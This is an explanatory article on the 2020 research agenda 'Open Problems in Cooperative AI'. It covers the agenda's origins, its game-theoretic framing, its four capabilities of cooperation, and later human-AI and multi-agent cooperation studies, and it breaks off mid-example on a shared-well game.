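# The 2020 agenda "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

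## What the agenda is and the game theory it relies on

Cooperative AI is research in artificial intelligence that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), or "the agenda" for short, proposed it as a field of its own. The agenda gathers existing work on cooperation from computer science, economics, political science and biology, and lists questions for AI researchers to take up. It contains no new AI system or training experiments.

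Eight people wrote the agenda. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven worked at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns: Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and Kate Larson, who also held a post at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Most of them came from research on systems of several interacting AI agents, and they admit that their review of earlier work focuses heavily on that field. But the agenda's account of why promises fail draws a good deal on work by scholars of war and international relations.

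The first draft of the agenda dates from August 2019. On 4 June 2020 a short statement of the idea began to circulate among possible co-organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main yearly conferences on machine learning. The statement went public on 1 September, and the workshop took place online on 12 December. In its public programme, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the first talk is a half-hour presentation of the agenda by Graepel and Dafoe. The agenda was prepared for the workshop, but the final text is dated 15 December, three days later. An article in *Nature* and a foundation for the field followed.

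Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. An agent here is anything that makes choices: a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Chess poses no problem of cooperation because the players have no joint gain to find. Nor do two friends face one when they want to meet and can read each other's calendars, since they have hardly any difficulty in reaching their joint gain. Many machine agents act on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, and in those cases the welfare at stake is the principal's.

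After arguing for the field, "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" sorts opportunities for cooperation by how far the parties' interests agree, by whether the parties are people, machines or organisations, and by whether a researcher wants to make one party better at cooperating or to improve things for a whole population. It also distinguishes the field from related work, such as making a machine do what its user intends. The longest part of the paper covers four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The last part before the conclusion covers downsides. People who cooperate well can do so at the expense of outsiders, and many of the same skills can be used for threats and deception.

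The September statement already listed the four capabilities, but it described the fourth as "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions". The final text drops bargaining from the heading and covers it partly under communication and partly under institutions.

### The four capabilities on the road

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the capabilities with the problems a self-driving car faces among other drivers, both human and automated.

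Understanding means that an agent adequately takes into account what its actions will cause, how others will behave, or the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. For example, a self-driving car needs to recognise that a driver edging sideways in fast traffic is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry. It also needs to judge whether a pedestrian walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. The definition is deliberately broad and doesn't require conscious reasoning, so a driving program that has adapted to other drivers' habits through trial and error also counts as understanding them.

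Communication is the explicit sharing of information, which spares agents from having to infer everything from what others do. For example, a car has to understand a police officer who waves it through a junction. A car that sits still in a narrow car park may also need to tell the drivers behind it that it is waiting for somebody to pull out. Cars of different brands would have to exchange far more information to travel safely in a close convoy.

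Commitment is the ability to make a promise or a threat that others have reason to believe. Suppose car A wants to cross several busy lanes, and car B is willing to make room as long as A keeps moving and does not stay in B's lane. Once B has slowed down, A is free to stay. B can foresee this and may decline to slow down, so both miss an exchange that would have benefited them. Better sensors would not help, and neither would a clearer signal, since a driver who means to stay can send the same signal as one who means to move on. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also describes a driver who blocks a car park while waiting for a space, but would happily let the others past if they could commit to not taking it.

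Institutions are the systems of beliefs, norms or rules that shape how a group interacts, from driving conventions to courts. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of congestion pricing, a charge for using crowded roads, and ask which charge would do most for human welfare and whether AI could help work it out. They also imagine a navigation app that steers a whole population of drivers to a better pattern of traffic than they reach on their own. But each driver must have a reason to follow the app's directions. If ignoring the app saves ten minutes, people will ignore it, and traffic will no longer follow the better pattern.

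The four overlap, and one lane change can involve all of them. A's indicator light is communication, and B's guess about A's plan is understanding. Whether B should believe the light is a matter of commitment, and an institution, such as a traffic law with fines, may make it believable in practice.

The agenda's second example is preparation for pandemics. Countries would gain from sharing data on outbreaks and pooling supplies, but a government in a crisis has strong reasons to break its promise and keep its supplies at home. COVID-19 has killed millions of people, and estimates of the damage run to tens of trillions of dollars. The authors add that the field will not start with global problems of this size.

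### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The agenda states most of its arguments in the language of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, strategies available to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The payoffs need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a player's payoffs are supposed to reflect everything the player cares about, and that two saints who want to feed the children of different cities can end up in as bad a conflict as two thieves.

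In a simple invented game, two clinics, North and South, exchange patient records. Each must choose a file format, A or B, without knowing what the other will choose. If the formats differ, neither clinic can read the other's files. If they match, the exchange works, but better with A than with B.

| | South chooses A | South chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **North chooses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **North chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

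North picks the row and South picks the column. The first number in the cell where they meet is North's payoff and the second is South's.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If South chooses A, North's best response is A, which gives it 3 instead of 0. If South chooses B, North's best response is B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best response, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both clinics choose A and one where both choose B.

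The second equilibrium is worse than the first, but it is stable. If both clinics use B and North alone moves to A, North's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Moving both clinics from B to A would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Nash equilibrium concerns whether an arrangement will last, regardless of how good it is. The Pareto test compares outcomes but does not show how to get from one to the other. It also does not measure fairness, since a change that gives the whole gain to one side passes it.

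The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from traffic, based on work by Ross and LaCasse. In some cities, drivers race through yellow lights and others pause when their light turns green. In other cities, drivers slow down at yellow and go immediately on green. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, because a driver who departs from the local custom risks a collision. The second is better for everyone because it lets more cars turn across oncoming traffic in each light cycle, but the first is far more common.

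In a footnote, Dafoe and colleagues suggest a more precise definition of cooperation using these terms, which is reaching a Pareto-better combination of actions when a worse one was possible. By this definition, the clinics cooperate when they choose A together, but they would not be cooperating if B did not exist. Their problem is among the easiest of its kind. One telephone call would probably settle it, because neither side has any reason to lie. The games in the agenda's own tables are harder. In the assurance game, one player is unsure what the other wants, and in the Stag Hunt, the better equilibrium is riskier to aim for. In Chicken, the players prefer different equilibria, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome both would prefer is not an equilibrium.

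### Playing again tomorrow

Most dealings between people, firms or machines happen more than once, and game theorists handle this with a discount factor, written δ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A payoff of 1 in the next round counts as δ today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that counts as δ², and so on. The factor can stand for impatience, or for the chance that the relationship ends before the next round. To find what a steady payoff π is worth if it goes on for ever, call the total y. Then

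y = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π + δy,

and so y = π/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30 and a payoff of 2 is worth 20. (In the clinics' table only the order of the numbers mattered. Once payoffs from different rounds go into one sum, their size matters too.)

Suppose the clinics are stuck on format B, and North moves to A this year, expecting South to follow next year. If South does, each clinic gets 0 this year and 3 in every later year, which is worth 3δ/(1 − δ). Staying on B is worth 2/(1 − δ), so moving is better if δ is above two thirds. When δ is 0.9, moving is worth 27 and staying is worth 20. When δ is 0.5, moving is worth 3 and staying is worth 4. Patience therefore helps a group leave a bad equilibrium, but only if North has good reason to expect South to follow.

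Repetition also lets players reward and punish each other, as in tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Dafoe and colleagues call tit-for-tat a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but this is correct only at one exact value of δ, as Magazinnik shows in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player would want to depart from the strategy at any point, even after somebody has already done so. After one defection, however, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting forever. If δ is above the critical value, the player whose turn it is to punish would do better to forgive. If δ is below it, the players would rather not cooperate in the first place. With the payoffs in the agenda's table, the critical value is exactly one third.

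The wider claim holds despite this slip in an example. Tit-for-tat is still an ordinary Nash equilibrium among sufficiently patient players. Magazinnik also describes an adjusted version that punishes a defection once and then lets both sides return to cooperation, and a range of discount factors meets its conditions.

### Reinforcement learning and the AI of 2020

Game theory usually starts from players who can work out their best strategy, but the machines discussed in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" mostly have to learn theirs. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, describes reinforcement learning as learning to behave more successfully from a reward, a signal about the quality of one's behaviour. The agent acts, the situation changes, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward. Over many trials, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward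 in the long run. It needs no advance information about how its surroundings work or where the rewards lie. Deep reinforcement learning, the version behind the best-known results, combines this with large neural networks.

Machine learning's terms map fairly directly onto those of game theory, with reward corresponding to payoff and policy to strategy. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. This is harder than learning alone because each agent's environment includes other learners that keep changing, so an agent that has adapted to its partners may do badly once they change. Like the two clinics, a group of learners can also settle into a stable pattern that is worse for all of them than another they could reach.

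Dafoe and colleagues say they are especially impressed by deep learning and reinforcement learning, and this shapes what they ask for. They want training environments where agents need cooperative skill to succeed, and where that skill is measurable and hard but possible to learn.

When "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" appeared in 2020, the famous successes of AI were in games. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and learning systems had since made great progress at the video game StarCraft II and at two-player poker. All of these are zero-sum games, in which one side can gain only what the other loses. Team games such as Dota 2 added cooperation, but only within each team. A smaller body of work studied games in which players share a goal, such as the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked, or are partly allies and partly rivals, as in the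 board game Diplomacy. DeepMind's Diplomacy agents played without messages, so they made and broke alliances only through their moves.

Language was the weaker side. The most advanced text generator that Dafoe and colleagues could cite was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced that year. It could continue a passage fluently, but a second phase of training, which ACM describes as applying reinforcement learning to human feedback, came into wide use only with ChatGPT two years later. Dafoe and colleagues thought that perhaps the greatest challenge in communication was common ground between people and machines, the shared background that gives messages a meaning. As an example of what more capable AI might do, they described an assistant that could answer many of its owner's emails as well as a human assistant would.

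Agents of roughly that kind are now in use and run on language models. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) starts from the fact that these agents act increasingly independently for people and organisations but have no credible way to bind themselves. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) deals with agents that share work on robots and vehicles by messaging each other. In its experiments, two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the messages arrive late.

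## The case for making cooperation a research field

Dafoe and colleagues base their case for a new field on four claims. First, opportunities to cooperate are everywhere and important. Second, machine learning research has nonetheless spent much of its effort on games that leave no room for cooperation. Third, researchers who study cooperation in different disciplines interact too little, and a named field would get them talking. Fourth, the work should start early because conventions are hard to change once people and machines have settled into them.

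### How common is common interest?

Players can cooperate in any game except one of pure conflicting interest, such as chess, where whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's. In a game of pure common interest, the players' payoffs rise together, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. Games between these extremes have mixed motives. The buyer and seller of a used car, for example, may both prefer a sale to no sale, but they disagree about the price.

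According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the economist Thomas Schelling turned attention away from zero-sum games in 1960 and stressed that almost all decisions involving several people mix common and conflicting interests. Dafoe and colleagues support the same view by counting possible games, using a taxonomy that Robinson and Goforth popularised.

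A game with two players and two choices each has four outcomes. If each player ranks them from best to worst without ties, there are 24 possible rankings per player and 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or columns of the table gives another layout of the same game, and each game has four layouts, so there are 144 distinct games. *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024) gives the same calculation. The number falls to 78 if games that differ only in which player is which also count as the same.

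In a game of pure conflict, the second player's ranking is the exact reverse of the first's. Only 6 of the 144 games are like this. In another 6, the rankings are identical, which makes them games of pure common interest. The remaining 132 are mixed.

The four outcomes form six pairs, and for each pair the players either agree or disagree about which outcome is better. When they agree, moving from the worse outcome to the better one is a Pareto improvement.

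| Pairs on which the players agree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 6 | 18 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 18 | 6 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the 18 games with a single point of agreement. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they disagree about every other pair. The most famous cooperation problem is therefore a game close to pure conflict. Many games with common interest, however, pose no difficulty. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (2019) classes a quarter of the 144 games as win-win, meaning that both players rank the same outcome first. In some of these, the players would reach that outcome without help. The count shows that only a small share of the possible games are pure conflict, but it does not show that the rest pose cooperation problems in the agenda's sense, which requires the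 joint gain to be hard to reach.

Adding a third player makes complete opposition almost impossible. If none of the three players is indifferent between two outcomes, at least two of them must prefer the same one, so those two share an interest. Dafoe and colleagues note in a footnote that the exceptions involve a lot of indifference, as in a series of separate duels where nobody can interfere in anybody else's.

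*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020), which shares three authors with the agenda, describes games in which two players could gain by joining forces against a third. In one, called Matching, three players each choose one of two actions and share a prize of 1. If all three match, each gets a third. Otherwise, the player whose action differs from the other two gets nothing, and the others get half each. If one player stubbornly repeats the same action, the other two can get half each by both choosing the opposite action, but a player who tries this alone gets nothing. In simulations, two simple learning agents almost always ended up copying the stubborn player and getting a third each. Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 three-player games with a fixed total payoff. In 54% of them, a stubborn player could put the other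 two in a position where they would gain by joining forces but had reason, from greed or fear, not to.

This common interest is rather limited. The total prize in Matching is fixed, so the allies gain only what the third player loses, and no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other. Dafoe and colleagues concede this when they write that two players may cooperate "if only against the third player".

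Two parties can also have common interests that their rankings of the outcomes don't show. Suppose a factory gains 1 from working at night and its neighbour loses 10. They rank the two outcomes in opposite order, but if the neighbour can pay the factory 5 to stop, both come out ahead. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues more generally that a costly action that benefits the other side can create common interest, unless the payoffs are perfectly opposed in size as well as in order.

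None of this shows how often each kind of game comes up in life. Counting 144 types gives each the same weight, however common it is. Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs and found that few were close to constant-sum, but real interactions are not random. People set up some of them as contests, such as elections and lawsuits, and they look for partners with whom they expect to gain. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare in the real world.

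Psychologists have begun to measure how people depend on one another in daily life. *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* notes how little evidence there was on this. Its first study used experience sampling, in which people are questioned repeatedly as they go about their lives, with 139 romantic couples. Van Lange and Columbus (2021) report that people rated 59% of situations with strangers above the midpoint of a scale of mutual dependence, and describe such encounters as "fairly benign" on average. That fits the agenda's claim reasonably well, though these are people's impressions of their own encounters, and firms, states and machines may be different.

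### Machine learning's taste for conflict

AI's famous victories in chess, Go and two-player poker all came in games of pure conflict. To see whether the pattern went beyond these cases, Dafoe and colleagues looked at citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to guess whether a paper on multi-agent problems dealt with common interest, mixed motives or conflict. Then they calculated, for papers in several fields, what share of their citations to multi-agent work went to each category.

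| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations going to pure-conflict work |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

The difference between fields is so large that it would take many mislabelled papers to remove it. But the keywords are a rough proxy, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge, and a citation doesn't always show what a paper is about. Hughes and colleagues, for example, open their paper on alliances by citing work on backgammon, checkers, chess, Hex, Go and poker to explain why they are doing something else. A keyword count would presumably classify most of those citations as conflict. Even in machine learning, at least 85% of the multi-agent citations were to work that wasn't purely about conflict. The numbers therefore support the claim that machine learning focused on conflict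 more than neighbouring fields did, but give less support to the idea that it studied little else.

Researchers also had good reasons to favour two-player zero-sum games. In these games, a maximin strategy, meaning one whose worst result is as good as possible, is also part of a Nash equilibrium. It guarantees the player at least that result whatever the opponent does, and a computer can find it quickly by linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints. If there are several equilibria, the player can safely pick a strategy from any of them.

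Other games lack these conveniences. In the earlier example of the two clinics, North's most cautious plan is to choose format A at random two times in five. This yields 1.2 on average whatever South does, although both clinics could have had 3. If North chooses A, as one equilibrium requires, and South chooses B, as another requires, both get nothing. Equilibria are also harder to compute. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that nobody knows an efficient general method for finding mixed Nash equilibria, in which players randomise, even with only two players.

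Progress is also easier to measure in zero-sum games. Researchers can test a chess program against a human expert, and the size of the game gives a rough idea of its difficulty. Hughes and colleagues observe that there is no agreed measure of performance for games that aren't zero-sum.

The apparent neglect of cooperation was therefore partly a sensible order of work, and some results from games of pure conflict carried over. Research on poker produced counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its play according to how much better its other options would have done. Researchers later used it to improve performance in games with mixed motives. A rule made for pure conflict can also work well outside it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games with room for joint gain in which two players using the maximin rule each do better than they would in any Nash equilibrium.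 That advantage survives small changes in the payoffs only if at least one player has three or more actions, which rules out two-by-two games. These results concern decision rules and don't show what a learning system picks up from years of chess.

Dafoe and colleagues observe that by 2020 researchers who train several agents together seemed to be turning from games of pure conflict to games with a shared goal, such as Hanabi and Overcooked, and they see growth in mixed-motive work too. This shift makes the complaint that the field focuses too much on conflict less urgent. The remaining concern is mostly about mixed motives, because problems of trust and commitment arise only when agents' interests partly conflict. A research programme that moved from chess, which is purely competitive, to Hanabi, which is purely cooperative, would miss those problems.

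### Starting before conventions harden

Cooperation depends heavily on vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols that people inherit from earlier dealings. Dafoe and colleagues infer that, all else equal, earlier research is better, because developers are deploying more and more AI systems and could accidentally lock in a poor equilibrium. The clinic example shows how this might happen. Two clinics stuck on the worse file format can agree to switch over the telephone, but ten thousand cannot, because none of them gains by switching until it expects many others to switch.

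This seems right, but the qualifier "all else equal" matters, because a poor early standard may stick. Most of the learning agents of 2020 did not use natural language, and a protocol designed around them might have suited today's language-model agents badly. The argument is therefore stronger for early research than for early standards. Researchers can revise a vocabulary or a test environment fairly easily, but a protocol that thousands of firms have built into their products is much harder to replace. The agenda itself favors systems that are "forward compatible" with later advances in cooperation, which is probably the safer aim.

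### Was any of this new?

An obvious objection is that the field already existed. In the 1980s, Rosenschein and Genesereth's *Deals Among Rational Agents* formally described how machine agents with different goals could use promises and deals to reach results that they could not coordinate without communication. By the 1990s, a research community was working on such problems.

Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, is the hardest case for anyone who wants to call the agenda new. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, based the article on a prize lecture from 1995. She argued that people who build interacting agents should borrow from game theory, operations research, physics and the social sciences, and she sorted problems along five dimensions:

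- whether the agents share a goal or are "self-motivated"
- whether their designers can agree on rules in advance
- how many agents there are
- whether people take part
- what communication and computation cost

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that these dimensions recur in their own paper. They also credit Kraus with arguing that problems involving "mixed motives" (their phrase) deserved study alongside those of pure common interest. If anything, their summary understates how established this study already was. Kraus notes that research on distributed AI already had two standard branches, one for agents with a common goal and one for self-motivated agents.

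She also had working systems. One of them, Diplomat, played the board game Diplomacy against people, negotiating in a restricted form of natural language. It had no way to enforce agreements, and any player could lie or break a promise. Diplomat looked for deals that benefited both sides, on the reasoning that a neglected partner would soon find a better offer elsewhere, and it showed an advantage over the people it negotiated with. It was handling understanding, communication and broken promises more than twenty years before the agenda.

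The main change by 2020 was in the technology. Kraus and her colleagues wrote Diplomat's negotiating rules by hand, drawing on guides for human negotiators. Dafoe and colleagues point out that researchers had long thought open systems with many different agents would need agents that learn, and that learning had now improved enough to make this worth trying. They write of a need to "reinvigorate" research, and so more or less acknowledge that earlier work existed.

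Their main reply to the objection is about what a research field is. It is a mistake, they argue, to define one by which topics it contains, much as it is not very meaningful to say that biology is just applied chemistry. A field is a bet about "where productive conversations lie". The bet here is that useful conversations about cooperation are failing to happen because scattered lines of work have no common aim and no shared theory or vocabulary, and because nobody is deliberately bringing the communities together, including those outside AI. For the same reason, Dafoe and colleagues say they want more than an umbrella term. They also think the name matters. "Multi-agent AI" describes a kind of system, while "Cooperative AI" tells people what the research is for, as "AI safety" does. (How the field differs from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its principal intends,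 is a separate question.)

This is a fair answer to the charge of redundancy, since old topics can still benefit from being studied together. It is a weaker argument that the bet is a good one. Kraus called for much the same mixing of disciplines in the 1990s, so either the conversations took place, and the new field has less to add, or a call of this kind was not enough to start them. Dafoe and colleagues do not say what would count as losing the bet. One test would be to repeat their citation count some years later and see whether machine learning papers had begun to cite more work on mixed motives. There is also some tension between the wish for a "technically precise" scope and a field that covers everything from auction design to translation software.

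Five researchers who did not work on the agenda had a similar idea at almost the same time. Their white paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020), is part of a series that computing researchers prepare every four years for US policymakers and the public. The Computing Community Consortium (2020), which runs the series, released the paper on 19 November, less than four weeks before the date on the agenda.

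The white paper is much shorter than the agenda and gives more attention to people working with machines. Bertino and colleagues ask, for instance, whether an assistant that sees someone eat a candy bar should help them get more candy or get to the gym as they had planned. They use "cooperation" more broadly than Dafoe and colleagues do, applying it even to the separate programs that control a robot's arm and leg, which have no interests of their own to reconcile. They also want a federally funded research programme, whereas Dafoe and colleagues mostly address other researchers. Both groups want computer scientists to work with psychologists, lawyers and economists, and both discuss self-interested agents and how to design rules that lead such agents to good results. But Bertino and colleagues do not treat commitment, one of the agenda's four capabilities, as a separate topic.

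## Who is meant to cooperate, and how this differs from alignment

Dafoe and colleagues wanted research on several kinds of cooperation, and they drew the range as a figure with six panels.

The first panel shows two people with a problem to solve together. In the second, they have an AI tool to help them, such as a translation program. The third shows one person and one capable AI agent, such as an assistant that answers email. The person is drawn above the machine because the person's wishes take priority. In the fourth, two people each have an AI agent, and the agents increasingly deal with each other directly, as fully self-driving cars might. In the fifth, someone wants to improve things for a whole population, perhaps by changing a policy or a social media platform. The sixth adds organisations, which have cooperation problems both internally and with each other.

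The figure therefore covers three main targets: people cooperating with AI, AI systems cooperating with each other, and people cooperating with AI's help. A method that works for one may fail for another. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that did well among other automated cars but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves by inching forward at junctions. AI systems dealing only with each other can exchange more information and respond more closely to each other's strategies, but they may develop signals that people can't interpret. Adding just one AI agent to a group of people can change how the people treat one another.

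Researchers also have to decide whose welfare to work for. Those who take what the agenda calls the individual perspective try to help one party reach its goals among others, for instance by making one car better at merging. They look for a good strategy given how others will respond. Those who take the planner perspective try to raise everyone's welfare, for instance by changing the rules for merging. They study which stable patterns a population settles into and what would move it to a better one.

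Each perspective needs some of the other. A planner who doesn't know what drivers want will set bad rules, and a very capable cooperator will sometimes see that the whole group needs a new arrangement. Unlike the individual, the planner also faces the difficulty of choosing a measure of social welfare. A road charge might save most drivers ten minutes a day but price a few off the road. Dafoe and colleagues leave the choice open, writing only of "some notion of social welfare".

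### People and AI in a shared kitchen

Much of the research on people cooperating with AI uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a cramped kitchen carry ingredients to pots, wait for the soup to cook, fetch dishes and serve it. Both get the same reward for each delivery, so neither can gain by letting the other down, but they can easily get in each other's way. When they meet head-on, they can pass as long as they both move to their left or both to their right.

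An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself only meets partners with its own habits. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that agents trained without human data played very well with copies of themselves but drastically worse with a simulated human.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried a remedy that needed no records of human play. (McKee and another team member, Edward Hughes, also worked on the agenda.) The team trained 32 agents separately and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-skilled and fully trained. Then they froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to work with them. The 32 agents had different habits because they had learned separately, and the earlier versions stood in for clumsy partners.

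The team recruited 114 people online for the test. Each played 20 one-minute games with various agents in various kitchens, and after every second game they reported which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams of a person and the new agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any of three rival agents, one of which had trained with an imitation of human play. People also preferred the new agent to all three. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to understand they had to go around a person in their way, while others got stuck until the person moved.

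The new agent cooperated much better when its training included less skilled partners. With a simulated human, its team averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The agent that had trained with less skilled partners also did better with real people.

These agents had practised in the same kitchens where they later played with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in kitchens that were new to it. The agent had trained with varied partners in computer-generated kitchens and had also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some anticipation of the partner's move. In the test, 73 people each played short games with six kinds of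 agent in one of two kitchens. The new agent earned the highest average score, even though four of the other five had trained on those layouts. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

AI systems still cooperate less well with people than with each other. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 participants, teams of a person and an AI generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, partly because some participants knew the game better than others. The progress is still real, but it concerns working with a stranger who wants the same thing, so no player in these kitchen games has a reason to lie or break a promise.

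### Dozens of agents and one theorem

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof for human readers in 1995. For a computer to check such a proof, someone has to rewrite it so that a program, in this case Lean, can verify every step. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days. They proved 30,300 smaller theorems, used 29,500 of them in the final proof, and wrote 13 million lines of code. Their only mathematical help from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do first.

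After some early success, the first teams of agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded once the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University built. Prove2Me maps which statements depend on which others, so agents can see what needs proving next and work in parallel. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement, so agents can find and reuse one another's results. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind the platform, credits it with making the proof possible. This was a single project and not a controlled comparison, so the size of the platform's contribution is uncertain, but the first teams' failure suggests that it was considerable.

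In some ways this was an easy case of cooperation. All the agents worked for one principal and towards one goal, so their interests did not conflict. Lean checked every proof, so no agent had to trust another's work. The agents still had to divide the labour and keep a shared picture of what was done, and this alone was enough to make the first teams fail. The remedy was also one a planner would use, since it changed the workspace that all the agents shared.

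A smaller trial came a little closer to cooperation between separate parties. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions, collaborating only through Prove2Me, took three days to produce a computer-checked proof of another well-known result, Vinogradov's Three Primes Theorem. But here too, Anthropic's researchers had set a common goal.

### A machine that drafts agreements

The best-known experiment on people cooperating with AI's help tested the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that writes statements for groups whose members disagree. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Tantum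 Collins, who co-wrote the agenda, was part of the team.

Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts. The members ranked these themselves, wrote private criticisms of the winner, and ranked a new set of statements that took the criticisms into account.

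Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each group to mediate. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Separate raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summed up the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

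Discussions through the machine also increased agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap in size between the two camps, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores zero. Agreement did not rise when people only read each other's opinions. The team found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

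Later work questions the machine's purpose and whether people would want to use it. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the system. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never argued for steering discussion towards consensus. It also takes from the critics the lesson that approval is not enough, because people must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, although the study asked about the idea without showing them any AI output. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, such tools let organisers handle far more contributions but only modestly broaden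 the range of people who contribute.

A further limit is that participants only had to endorse a text. Nobody had to pay for a policy or keep a promise afterwards. Tessler and colleagues make good faith a condition for using the machine. Good faith matters because, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) points out, the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight. If money or power depended on the text, people who knew this might exaggerate their objections.

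### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a problem of vertical coordination, because the principal's intentions have priority over the AI system's. Horizontal coordination is between several principals whose preferences all count. They treat horizontal problems as central to Cooperative AI and alignment as largely outside it, since the field takes the parties' basic preferences as given.

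If alignment succeeds, an AI and its principal have a pure common interest, which is only one extreme in the range of games. Alignment doesn't change what other principals want, so Dafoe and colleagues think alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, draw water from the same well, and each has an AI agent that runs the pumps. Both agents are perfectly aligned, so each pursues exactly its owner's goals. Each can pump moderately or heavily, and heavy pumping lowers the water for both farms. The payoffs are as follows, with Ana's first.

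| | Ben's agent pumps moderately | Ben's agent pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent pumps moderately** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana's agent pumps heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

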